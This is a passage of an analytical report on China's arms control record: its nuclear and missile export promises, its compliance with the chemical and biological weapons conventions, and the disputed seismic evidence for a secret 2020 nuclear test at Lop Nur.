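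Beijing defended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan as peaceful and said inspectors would have access to the reactors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011). This addressed the charge that China was helping Pakistan build bombs, but not the charge that it broke the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule. China could also point out that the group had exempted India in 2008, even though India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

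### The promise on Iran

China gave up more in Iran. In 1995 it suspended the sale of two power reactors. In October 1997, just before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington, it agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to finish two existing projects fairly quickly. It also ended its support for a plant to prepare uranium for enrichment, and had already refused to sell a research reactor well suited to making plutonium. In return, Clinton made the certification that Congress required before the 1985 agreement on nuclear trade could take effect.

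This promise went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required, as Medeiros points out. Iran was a member, so China could legally have sold it civilian reactors under safeguards. The episode is somewhat hard to explain on the exploitation view, since China gave up lawful business with a friendly country. Supporters of that view can answer that China got something valuable in return, access to American reactors.

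Beijing was reluctant to admit that it had promised anything. A few days after the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "the question of assurance does not exist" because China and Iran had no nuclear cooperation. An American official had just described the assurances as "clear-cut" and "specific". The Wisconsin Project published both remarks in a collection of statements.

China acted on the promise at least once. In early 1998 American officials quietly raised concerns about a planned export of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, and the Chinese government investigated and canceled the deal. But in 2001 the CIA dropped its judgment that China appeared to be keeping the promise, and in 2003 its director warned that Chinese firms might be "backing away" from it.

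Diplomats said in 2006 that Iran had used Chinese uranium gas to speed up its enrichment program. This does not establish a breach, because the gas may have come from uranium that China sold Iran in 1991. Kan reports that a company in Dalian supplied Iran with special steel, aluminum and graphite in 2007. These materials could help Iran build centrifuges, but the sales were much smaller than the reactor sales China had given up.

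### Missile promises and their exceptions

No treaty bans missile exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which Western governments set up in 1987, is a set of voluntary guidelines. It mainly covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. China supplied Saudi Arabia with longer-range missiles in 1988, then agreed not to export similar ones. The table shows the pattern its later promises followed, based on Kan, Einhorn and a timeline in the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001).

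| What came to light | American pressure or offer | Chinese promise | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile technology for Pakistan | Sanctions in 1991, which Washington ended after the promise | 1992: to follow the regime's guidelines | Delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan that November |
| Further missile transfers to Pakistan | New sanctions in 1993, which Washington again ended | October 1994: to export no more complete ground-to-ground missiles of the regime's class | No evidence of further complete missiles by 2003, but continued sales of parts and technology |
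| More help for Pakistan's missiles after 1998 | Threat of sanctions; a halt to licenses for launching American satellites in China | November 2000: not to help any country develop missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001 |
| Those shipments | Sanctions in September 2001; a presidential summit due in October 2002 | August 2002: published the export controls it had promised in 2000 | Washington sanctioned more Chinese firms in 2003 and many times since |

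The wording of Beijing's commitment left it room to keep exporting missile technology. The regime has guidelines and an annex listing the controlled parts and technology, and the State Department told Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. A government that follows the guidelines without the annex can refuse to sell a missile but still sell its motor, guidance equipment and production machinery. China also kept honoring contracts signed before November 2000, until Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, told Beijing in 2002 that this "grandfathering" should stop.

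Chinese ministries had been looking for export sales since 1979, eight years before Western suppliers agreed to leave the market under the Missile Technology Control Regime. China's later sales into that market look like exploitation of Western restraint, and the regime may have brought China customers, but the policy of selling was already in place.

The exploitation view better explains why exports of complete missiles stopped while exports of components continued. It predicts that China will comply where others would catch violations, and a complete missile is much easier to spot than a crate of parts. However, the same pattern would appear if Beijing controlled its large state missile makers but not the many smaller firms that trade in components.

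### Taiwan as the price of restraint

Beijing repeatedly asked why it should limit its exports while the United States armed Taiwan. Washington had said in 1982 that it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China withdrew from talks on arms control in the Middle East. Two months later, China delivered the M-11s to Pakistan. Kan thinks China had probably already planned the delivery, although it looks like retaliation for the F-16 sale.

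By 1998 the demand had become a proposed exchange in which China would stop selling missiles to Iran if the United States promised not to sell missile defenses to Taiwan. The White House reportedly considered this, but the two sides reached no agreement. In July 2000 China reportedly warned that it would continue its missile exports if Taiwan got American missile defenses. An unnamed Chinese official said in 2002 that arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

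In 1998 China also stopped reporting its arms trade to a United Nations register, in protest because the United States listed exports to Taiwan there. It resumed in 2007. Gill and Medeiros note that China had reported every year before the protest.

Here China asked directly for reciprocity, but the two governments disagreed about what counted as reciprocal. American officials treated missiles that could carry nuclear weapons as a separate issue from conventional arms for Taiwan's defense, while Chinese officials thought each country was selling weapons that threatened the other's interests. Because the United States never accepted the exchange, nobody knows whether China would have kept its side.

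China's conduct at least loosely followed the state of its relations with Washington. According to Einhorn, in 1997 and 1998 China refused to fulfill even some of its existing commitments to Pakistan's missile program. Its help resumed after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a year later, and Washington approved new arms for Taiwan. The arms for Taiwan may have contributed, but India's tests had also given China a strong reason to help Pakistan.

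State Department officials said that China did not use Taiwan as a bargaining tool in discussions about North Korea. On missile exports, however, Beijing treated its promises partly as favors to Washington that it could withdraw when relations soured.

### What Chinese companies still sell

According to American reports, Beijing has ended its own transfers, but companies in China still sell parts and materials. The Congressional Research Service reports that in April 2026 the State Department described "entities in China" as Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology. Washington has imposed sanctions over such trade in the past few years. In September 2024, for example, it penalized a Chinese entity for helping Pakistan obtain equipment to test large rocket motors, and in April 2025 it penalized five entities in a network buying propellant ingredients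 for Iran.

The word "entities" covers both state-owned corporations and one-man trading firms, so it gives little indication of who approved a sale. In 2004 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified that "in some cases" Chinese entities had acted without the government's knowledge, which implies that the government knew in other cases.

It would be hard for China to claim it did not know about Li Fangwei's missile exports to Iran. The United States sanctioned Li, also known as Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over these exports, and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Foreign reporters managed to contact him, but China did not arrest him.

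The State Department raised several missile cases with Beijing in 2022 and later reported that most remained unresolved. Vann Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, said in 2017 that China had not tried hard enough to stop such sales, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". That judgment is fair in a case like Li's, but less so for a small firm that nobody has identified to the authorities.

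### Pressure, image or learning

China's conduct has clearly improved since the early 1980s, but scholars disagree about why. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, gives much of the credit to American incentives and penalties. He argues that they persuaded China to accept nonproliferation principles, forced it to keep some promises and encouraged it to turn others into regulations. He adds that the results depended on how far China accepted each rule, whether its bureaucracy could enforce it, and what else its leaders wanted.

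The dates support him. China made the Iran promise before one summit, issued controls on dual-use nuclear goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses) before a second, and published its missile controls before a third.

American pressure explains when China made promises better than it explains which ones it kept. Washington imposed sanctions over missiles in 1991, 1993 and 2001 but decided against them over the ring magnets. If pressure alone had mattered, China should have become more restrained in its missile exports than in its nuclear exports, but Medeiros himself found the reverse. He thinks American policy also did some harm, because Chinese officials came to see some promises as part of a political bargain, and American missile defense plans then made them less willing to cooperate.

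Bates Gill, writing with Medeiros, gives more weight to China's image, as with the test ban. In August 1995, for example, a forum of Asian and Pacific governments encouraged its members to publish defense policy statements, and China issued its first arms control white paper about three months later. Concern for image could also explain why China's record improved more on nuclear exports than on missile exports. Most developing countries supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the missile regime was a club of suppliers that China had not helped to design. But this explanation fits the Iran case poorly, because China publicly denied giving the assurance and so gave up much of the credit.

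Alternatively, Chinese officials may have come to believe that the spread of these weapons was dangerous for China. In 1996, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston framed the question as "learning versus adaptation". A government that learns changes its beliefs or goals, while one that adapts changes its tactics and keeps its goals.

China certainly gained people who could learn about arms control. From the early 1980s, Stanford University hosted researchers from Chinese foreign ministry and military institutes, and some Chinese scholars who attended American programs founded their own after returning home. China hosted its first international arms control conference in 1988, and its foreign ministry opened an arms control department in 1997.

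The best evidence that officials changed their minds concerns Iran. Years after the 1997 promise, a senior Chinese official told Einhorn privately that China had stopped helping Iran because its own intelligence service, after considering information from the United States, had concluded that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. This is one official's recollection, told to an American who had long wanted China to reach that conclusion, but it would explain why China gave up sales that the treaty allowed.

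If China learned restraint, that restraint should also outlast the rewards that encouraged it. The American government itself says Beijing has not resumed direct nuclear proliferation or sales of complete missiles, although its relations with Washington are far worse than in 1997 and Taiwan still receives American arms. That counts against the idea that China limited its exports only in return for favors.

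China might no longer need the money, though. It began these exports mainly to earn hard currency, and it now has plenty, but a small company selling rocket propellant ingredients to Iran still has a financial motive.

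## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not. Comparing the two shows how China behaves under inspection and how little outsiders can learn about its conduct without inspections.

### The American renunciation of 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defense. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States lost fairly little by this unilateral restraint, because it kept its nuclear weapons and many of its officials doubted that germs would be reliable weapons.

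The renunciation helped make possible the convention, which took effect in March 1975. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but China, like each of the other permanent members, can veto an investigation. China acceded on November 15, 1984, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, assesses that China had an offensive program from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, a period that includes the fifteen years between Nixon's announcement and China's accession. If that is right, China did not start the program because of American restraint, but it also took a long time to reciprocate. If China was exploiting that restraint, the work should have sped up after 1969, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

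### What Washington alleges about biological weapons

The State Department makes separate charges about China's past biological weapons program and its current research. It says that China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague, cholera, tularemia, ricin and botulinum toxins, and that production seems to have taken place in Beijing and Lingbao. It also says it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated the program, as the Biological Weapons Convention requires.

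A program that lasted into the late 1980s would have violated the convention for several years after China joined in 1984. An earlier edition of the report put the end of the offensive work at 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022). The 2025 edition places the production before China signed the convention in 1972, but China never signed it and joined by accession instead.

The charge about current research is weaker. The State Department writes that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions worked on toxins and biotechnology with "potential" weapons applications, including marine toxins. The convention allows such work for protective or peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose and the quantity of toxin. The department says this research "raises concern" about China's compliance, but it states outright that Russia and North Korea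 have offensive programs and are violating the convention.

Press reports can overstate the charge. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the State Department said China's military was using artificial intelligence in this research. The department had written only that China was probably capable of using publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons.

Beijing maintains that it has always met its obligations. Since 1989 it has submitted the yearly reports that members exchange to build confidence, which cover subjects such as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories and defensive research. The State Department objects that China has never used them to disclose a past offensive program or its marine toxin research. The Washington Times reported in 2022 that Chinese officials had refused for two years in a row to meet American officials about these concerns. Beijing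 thereby passed up an easy chance to answer the charges, though an innocent government might also refuse out of resentment.

The State Department's findings are one government's accusations against a rival, and no international body has confirmed them. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The public version of the 2025 edition also gives no sources for the two production sites, though the department says more information may exist in classified form.

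The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), one of Beijing's harsher critics, judged in testimony to the U.S. International Trade Commission that the Chinese military is "likely not currently developing offensive biological weapons", though it thinks the basis for such a program exists.

### How much a clean record is worth

The convention can fail to expose even a very large weapons program. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that officially kept the treaty's documents, ran an enormous offensive program after ratifying it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach in January 1984, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the program in April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union had joined.

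This shows that an unproven accusation can be true and that a lack of proof is weak evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show whether China did the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is an even chance that a country has a secret chemical program and an even chance that it has a secret biological one. Inspectors would have an 80 percent chance of exposing the chemical program if it existed, while outsiders would have only a 20 percent chance of exposing the biological one. If nobody finds anything, the probability of a chemical program falls to about 17 percent, but that of a biological program only to about 44 percent.

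China says it wants to close this gap. It took part in negotiations on a verification protocol, which failed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Since 2023 it has argued in a working group of the convention's members that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), also want declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened in any way soon.

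China gives up little by making its proposal while other countries block it. Still, a government with a large secret program would take some risk by repeatedly asking for inspectors, because the other countries might one day agree. Beijing could show more commitment by giving a full account of its past work, which it can do without a protocol.

### A chemical program that China admitted

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and its legislature approved the treaty in 1996. China did not ratify it until April 25, 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. Beijing may have been waiting for Washington, as the reciprocity view would suggest, but both governments also faced the same deadline for joining as founding members.

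NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that, under this treaty, China did declare a small past offensive program and small facilities that had produced chemical warfare agents. China has since destroyed those facilities under international verification. It also declared a defensive program, which the treaty allows.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the treaty. According to a description published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, members regularly declare their relevant activities, and inspectors visit declared sites to see whether the declarations are accurate. A member can also request a *challenge inspection* of a site in another country that it suspects of a breach.

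China files its declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and OPCW (2026) lists it among the members that had reported their 2025 activities by the end of March 2026. The inspection totals come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 621 inspections by April 2023, including 475 of China's own chemical facilities and 146 concerning weapons that Japan had left behind. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), also from the ministry, puts the total at 710 by March 2025.

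The inspections have gone beyond ordinary factories. The treaty's strictest category, Schedule 1, covers chemicals with few uses outside weapons, though members may make small amounts to test gas masks and other protection. In June 2019, OPCW officials visited the laboratory where the Chinese military does this work.

Even with hundreds of inspections, most plants go unvisited in any given year. China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, and 1,390 of them were large enough to qualify for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. By China's figures, it received about 33 industrial inspections between April 2023 and the end of 2024, or roughly 20 a year. At that rate, the average interval between visits to a plant would be about 70 years, but inspectors don't choose plants at random. In 2022, 14 of the 15 inspections were at plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which have legitimate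 uses but could serve as weapons or ingredients for them.

### American doubts about chemical weapons

The US government's view of China's chemical weapons record has changed a great deal. The first four entries in the table come from NTI, the fifth from Rosa Hernández and Quinn's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (2022), and the last from the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

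| Year of report | American conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2003 | China has an active offensive research program and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
| 2005 | China could mobilize production, but it is unclear whether it has an active offensive research program |
| 2010 | The United States cannot confirm that China fully declared its past activities |
| 2011 | China accurately declared its past program |
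| 2022 | No conclusion, because of Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents |
| 2024 | The United States cannot certify China's compliance |

In 2003 the State Department suspected China of hiding chemical weapons, but eight years later the department accepted China's account of its past program. It is unclear how much inspections contributed to this change, and American intelligence may have mattered more. But China had made a detailed declaration that could be compared with the evidence, and the biological convention has never produced one.

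The reversal is also a reason for caution about the biological charges, since it shows that Washington can make a confident accusation about secret Chinese weapons and later stop supporting it.

The current concern is drugs such as powerful anesthetics that could serve as weapons by making people lose consciousness or stop breathing. They are hard to police because hospitals need similar drugs. The United States raised China's interest in these agents at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024. Nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, raised the same difficulty earlier because doctors have used it to treat cancer. In 2010 the State Department cited a spill of the chemical at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory. China should have declared its production despite its medical use.

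The United States could have requested a challenge inspection, a stronger tool than its annual reports, to look for the stockpile it suspected in 2003. Such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. But no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States may have feared revealing its sources or finding nothing.

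China accepted this rule for chemical weapons, though in the test ban talks it fought to require a large majority in favor of any inspection. It has never had to open a site under the rule, so it is unclear how it would react to a real request.

China's chemical exports have followed much the same course as its exports of missile parts. The United States penalized Chinese entities in 1997, 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2005 over exports of materials or equipment that could help make chemical weapons, particularly in Iran. China later brought its export rules into line with those of the Australia Group, a club of supplier countries it has not joined. It has published a few cases in which it stopped private companies from shipping such goods to Iran and North Korea. NTI attributes the remaining problems partly to the size of China's chemical industry and partly to local officials who may not want to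 confront powerful state-owned companies.

### The weapons Japan left behind

The chemical ban also gives China help it badly wants in destroying the many chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there when it lost the Second World War. The treaty requires Japan to pay for the work and to provide the experts and equipment. Japan had also used chemical weapons in China during the war. China's State Council Information Office counts 1,791 documented uses with more than 200,000 casualties, while NTI cites estimates of about 2,000 attacks and over 80,000 casualties.

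By May 2017 China and Japan had found about 56,000 abandoned Japanese chemical weapons at more than 90 locations, and inspectors had verified the destruction of about 46,000, according to OPCW (2017). These figures exclude an estimated 330,000 buried at Haerbaling in northeastern China. By China's count, 65,903 had been destroyed by March 2023. At the pace between 2017 and 2023, destroying 330,000 would take almost a century, although new equipment started work at Haerbaling in 2022.

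Japan has missed four deadlines, the first in 2007 and the latest in 2022. In November 2026 Beijing again urged it to speed up (CGTN, *China urges Japan to fulfill obligations on abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026). The inspectorate has been more generous. Its director-general commended both countries for their commitment in a 2024 statement to members, which also records a visit to the sites (OPCW, 2024). The next visit that Beijing publicized, in late summer 2026, brought diplomats from 12 countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026).

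China is more willing to have inspectors check Japan's work on the chemical weapons it abandoned in China than to let them do more in China's own factories. In March 2026 China asked the OPCW for stronger monitoring and verification of the abandoned weapons (China 2026). In 2023 it insisted that any improvement in industrial inspections should add no burden for companies.

China has also resisted letting the inspectorate assign blame. In June 2018 it was one of 24 members that voted against a decision allowing the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It then voted against the organization's budget for five years because the budget paid for that work. China argues that the treaty doesn't authorize such investigations. This objection fits a preference for inspectors who follow fixed procedures over ones who judge governments, but it also protected Syria and Syria's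 ally Russia from embarrassment.

### Why China let the inspectors in

The chemical ban is the best evidence on whether China will accept intrusive inspections, because foreign inspectors have visited Chinese sites under a binding treaty for almost thirty years. China's nuclear record offers no equivalent, because the test ban's inspections cannot begin until that treaty takes effect and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require China to open its reactors.

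China accepted the inspections partly because the rules are the same for everyone, unlike those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemical ban also required China's rivals to give up more. The United States and Russia declared tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons and had to destroy them all, while China declared only former production facilities. According to OPCW (2019), only one member still had declared weapons to destroy at the end of 2018. This was the United States, which finished in 2023.

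China also lost little military power by giving up chemical weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its chemical program had been small by its own account. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether China would give up a weapon it needed. Accepting inspections was a larger concession, because they exposed the world's largest chemical industry to foreigners who might learn commercial secrets.

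Staying out of the treaty would also have hurt China. The treaty bars members from trading Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 it has barred most trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals as well. Most industrial chemicals are on neither list, so the direct losses might have been modest. But China was expanding its exports in the 1990s, and its companies would have been at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. China would also have had no claim under the treaty to make Japan clean up the chemical weapons it had abandoned there.

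Supporters of all three views can explain why China joined on these terms. If the exploitation view is right, there should also be more evidence of cheating on the biological ban than on the chemical one, and the American accusations fit that pattern. But doubts about biological weapons would last longer even if China had obeyed both treaties, because the biological ban has no inspections to settle them.

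China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections is evidence against the claim that it will never accept intrusive checks. It is weaker evidence that China would accept inspections of its nuclear forces, because chemical inspectors do not learn where China keeps its missiles or how many warheads it plans to build.

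## Has China tested in secret since 1996?

The United States accuses China of breaking its testing moratorium at least once, on June 22, 2020. The ground shook in western China that day, but the public evidence can't establish whether a nuclear explosion caused it. This lack of proof does little to clear China, because its weapons designers still had reasons to test after the country's last acknowledged test in 1996, and the test ban's monitoring network can miss small explosions.

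### From concern to accusation

The State Department judged in an August 2019 compliance report that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (quoted in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The word "experiments" left open the possibility that the work was legal, and the department did not conclude that China had violated the test ban.

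Satellite images from 2020 to 2024 showed new roads, power lines, explosives storage and tunnels at Lop Nur, China's test site in the northwest. This is weak evidence of banned tests, because legal experiments can also take place in tunnels. SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

DiNanno made the first direct accusation in his Geneva speech on February 6, 2026. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said that the Chinese military had hidden the explosions because it knew they broke China's commitments. He did not give a yield for the 2020 test, although *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) treats the "hundreds of tons" as that test's yield.

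DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw released some data on February 17. He said the event, recorded by a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had a magnitude of 2.75 and occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. RBC-Ukraine quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Six days later in Geneva he was more cautious, calling it a "probable explosion", according to Newsday. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by February 17, when the Polish institute PISM published its analysis, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

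### What the station recorded

An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves that move the ground from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves in the June 2020 signal, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same with data from only one good station. According to Liang, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

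The location is also uncertain. A statement by Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organization, describes two very small events 12 seconds apart and gives approximate coordinates for each, which are about 59 kilometers apart (Floyd 2026). *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi 2026) puts both events more than 100 kilometers from the test site, while SWP places the event directly beneath it. Locations based on one station are rough, so the true distances could be quite different.

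Analysts also interpret the two signals differently. SWP thinks the first may have come from an explosion in an underground cavern and the second from the cavern's collapse. That would fit Yeaw's description of a single explosion. But a collapse happens where the explosion did, so this explanation works only if most of the 59 kilometers is measurement error. Two small earthquakes could also produce two signals. Yeaw said the recording was not typical of mining explosions.

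The strength of the seismic evidence depends partly on how American analysts chose this event. Suppose the area has one tremor of this size a week. If spies had already reported a test in a given hour, the chance of an unrelated tremor in that hour would be 1 in 168. If analysts had searched ten years of recordings for something that looked like an explosion, they would have had about 520 tremors to choose from, so finding one would be much weaker evidence of a test. DiNanno's claims about Chinese preparations and motives, which seismic data could not reveal, suggest that Washington has other intelligence. But Washington has not published it, so outsiders cannot judge how much it adds.

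Floyd's statements did not clarify the evidence. In October 2025, he claimed that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On the day of DiNanno's speech, he said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on June 22, 2020 (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Eleven days later, he disclosed the two small events and said the data could not establish their cause. Only this last statement makes clear that the network can't rule out a small test. Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the events earlier.

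Satellite images did not settle the question either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020. They saw no significant change, but a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. They also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur on the day of the alleged test. Floyd later confirmed two seismic events in the wider area, so the databases may leave out tremors this small.

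Radioactive material from the event would be direct evidence of a nuclear test, as Osugi points out, but nobody has announced finding any. This counts only slightly in China's favor, because a small explosion deep underground may release nothing that distant sensors can detect.

### How a cavern muffles an explosion

A country can make an underground test look smaller by exploding the device in a large cavity, a technique called *decoupling*. The hot gas expands into the empty space before it pushes on the walls, so less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves. The United States tried it in a salt dome in Mississippi, and the Soviet Union also ran experiments.

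The State Department estimates that the June 2020 signal corresponds to a yield of 10 tons if the device exploded in close contact with the rock. According to SWP, decoupling can reduce the measured yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. If China used it, the actual yield would have been:

- 10 tons × 20 = 200 tons, or
- 10 tons × 40 = 400 tons.

Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the event at 3 to 15 tons, if it was an explosion. Applying the same factors to that estimate would widen the range of possible yields to 60 to 600 tons.

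How well decoupling works also depends on the type of rock. In 2012 the US National Academies of Sciences reported that the most effective decoupling on record, in salt, reduced the measured yield by a factor of 70, but they expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it is in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, and a cavern in granite would not benefit from salt nearby.

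Even without decoupling, a 400-ton test would have been smaller than the 500 to 1,000 tons that the international monitoring network can reliably detect. China might still have wanted to muffle it, because seismologists can find much smaller explosions near old test sites by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier tests. Two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, wrote in 2020 that this method might detect explosions of a few tons or less. American sensors may also be more sensitive than the network's.

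Decoupling could also hide larger tests. If a cavern reduced the signal by a factor of 20, a 10-kiloton explosion would look like one of 500 tons, but a test that size would need a far larger cavern. A country planning such a test would take a considerable risk, because it could not be sure beforehand how well the cavern would work.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in legal weapons experiments are smaller. But that estimate assumes China muffled the explosion, so using it as evidence of a hidden nuclear test is circular. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from a chemical explosion of about 10 tons or an earthquake.

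### What China could have learned

The value of a secret test would depend on its size. The table lists the uses of nuclear explosions given in the 2012 National Academies report, as Liang summarizes it.

| Explanation | Approximate yield | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | None | None |
| Explosion in close contact with rock | 3 to 15 tons | If nuclear, safety tests and simple low-yield weapons |
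| Muffled nuclear explosion | 60 to 600 tons | Below 100 tons, the same uses; above that, improved designs and tests of compact weapons |

If China did test in secret, SWP thinks the most plausible purpose was to test a weapon design, perhaps for small battlefield warheads that China could use in a war over Taiwan. It thinks a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a safety test, which checks that an accident involving a warhead would not set off a nuclear explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may also have wanted to learn what another country's hidden test would look like.

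They also raise the possibility that a Chinese safety test went wrong. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT, forcing the evacuation of part of the Nevada test site. SWP points out that an accident could explain one event but not the continuing program that American officials allege.

### What counts as a nuclear test

The negotiators of the 1996 test ban treaty shared an understanding of what a nuclear explosion is but never wrote it into the text. The missing definition matters most for experiments that come close to starting a chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez explain that the fission that always occurs in plutonium is technically difficult to distinguish from a self-sustaining reaction. A Chinese scientist might believe in good faith that an experiment is legal when an American scientist would call it a test.

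Even allowing for this doubt, a nuclear yield of 10 tons would clearly cross the line. SWP puts the fission energy from an American subcritical experiment, which does not start a self-sustaining reaction, at about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. Ten tons is 100 billion times as much. If China crossed the line only slightly in June 2020, something else must have produced nearly all the seismic signal.

Rodgers and Bermudez want the five recognized nuclear powers to agree on a definition. If Washington insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allows monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons to unrestrained secret testing. China reportedly wanted about the same limit in 1996, if there had to be one. The proposal would make cheating easier to define, but China would probably gain more from it than the United States would.

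### China's denial and its refusals

Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation groundless on February 11 and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China's disarmament ambassador at the time, Shen Jian, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had never violated the treaty. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), a state-media article for the moratorium's 30th anniversary in July, presents the moratorium as continuous since 1996.

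The timing gives some support to the charge that the US accusation was a pretext. President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries more than three months before DiNanno described the 2020 event, and DiNanno connected the two. The energy secretary had ruled out nuclear explosions, but in February Yeaw told an audience that Washington would follow the standard set by China and Russia, which suggested that the United States might conduct small nuclear tests of its own.

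But the American suspicions were already public in 2019, so Washington did not invent them to justify Trump's testing order. The accusation could be a pretext and still be true, so Washington's interest in testing is a reason to ask for more evidence but does not show that the accusation is false.

China has also refused some steps that would make its denial easier to believe. Yeaw said China rejected a proposal in talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and China and Russia both declined.

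China's refusal to allow closer stations matters more than its refusal to visit Nevada, because stations near Lop Nur could help distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The visit would have revealed nothing about China's tests, though it might have put pressure on Beijing to open Lop Nur in return. Both refusals are consistent with hiding tests, but also with China's general reluctance to accept inspections outside a treaty.

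SWP gives China's silence too much weight when it writes that if Beijing does not answer openly, there would be strong grounds for concluding that it tested. China is also secretive about legal weapons work, so it would probably withhold some information whether or not it had tested.

If the test ban treaty were in force, Washington could ask China for an explanation and request an on-site inspection. The treaty also provides for voluntary advance notice of chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, which Osugi thinks might have prevented suspicion in this case. But a 10-ton chemical explosion would have been far below that threshold.

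China and the United States have both kept these tools unavailable by not ratifying the treaty. As a result, China lacks a good way to prove its innocence if it hasn't tested in secret, and the United States lacks a good way to convince other governments that China has, even if Washington is confident of it.

### Talks, an experiment and possible visits

Washington has also raised its suspicions with Beijing in private. Doubts about China's compliance with the test ban were part of the background to talks that the Wall Street Journal reported in September, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). According to the summary of the Journal's account in Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026), American officials met China's on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca and asked for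 a response to the accusation. Neither government has published China's reply.

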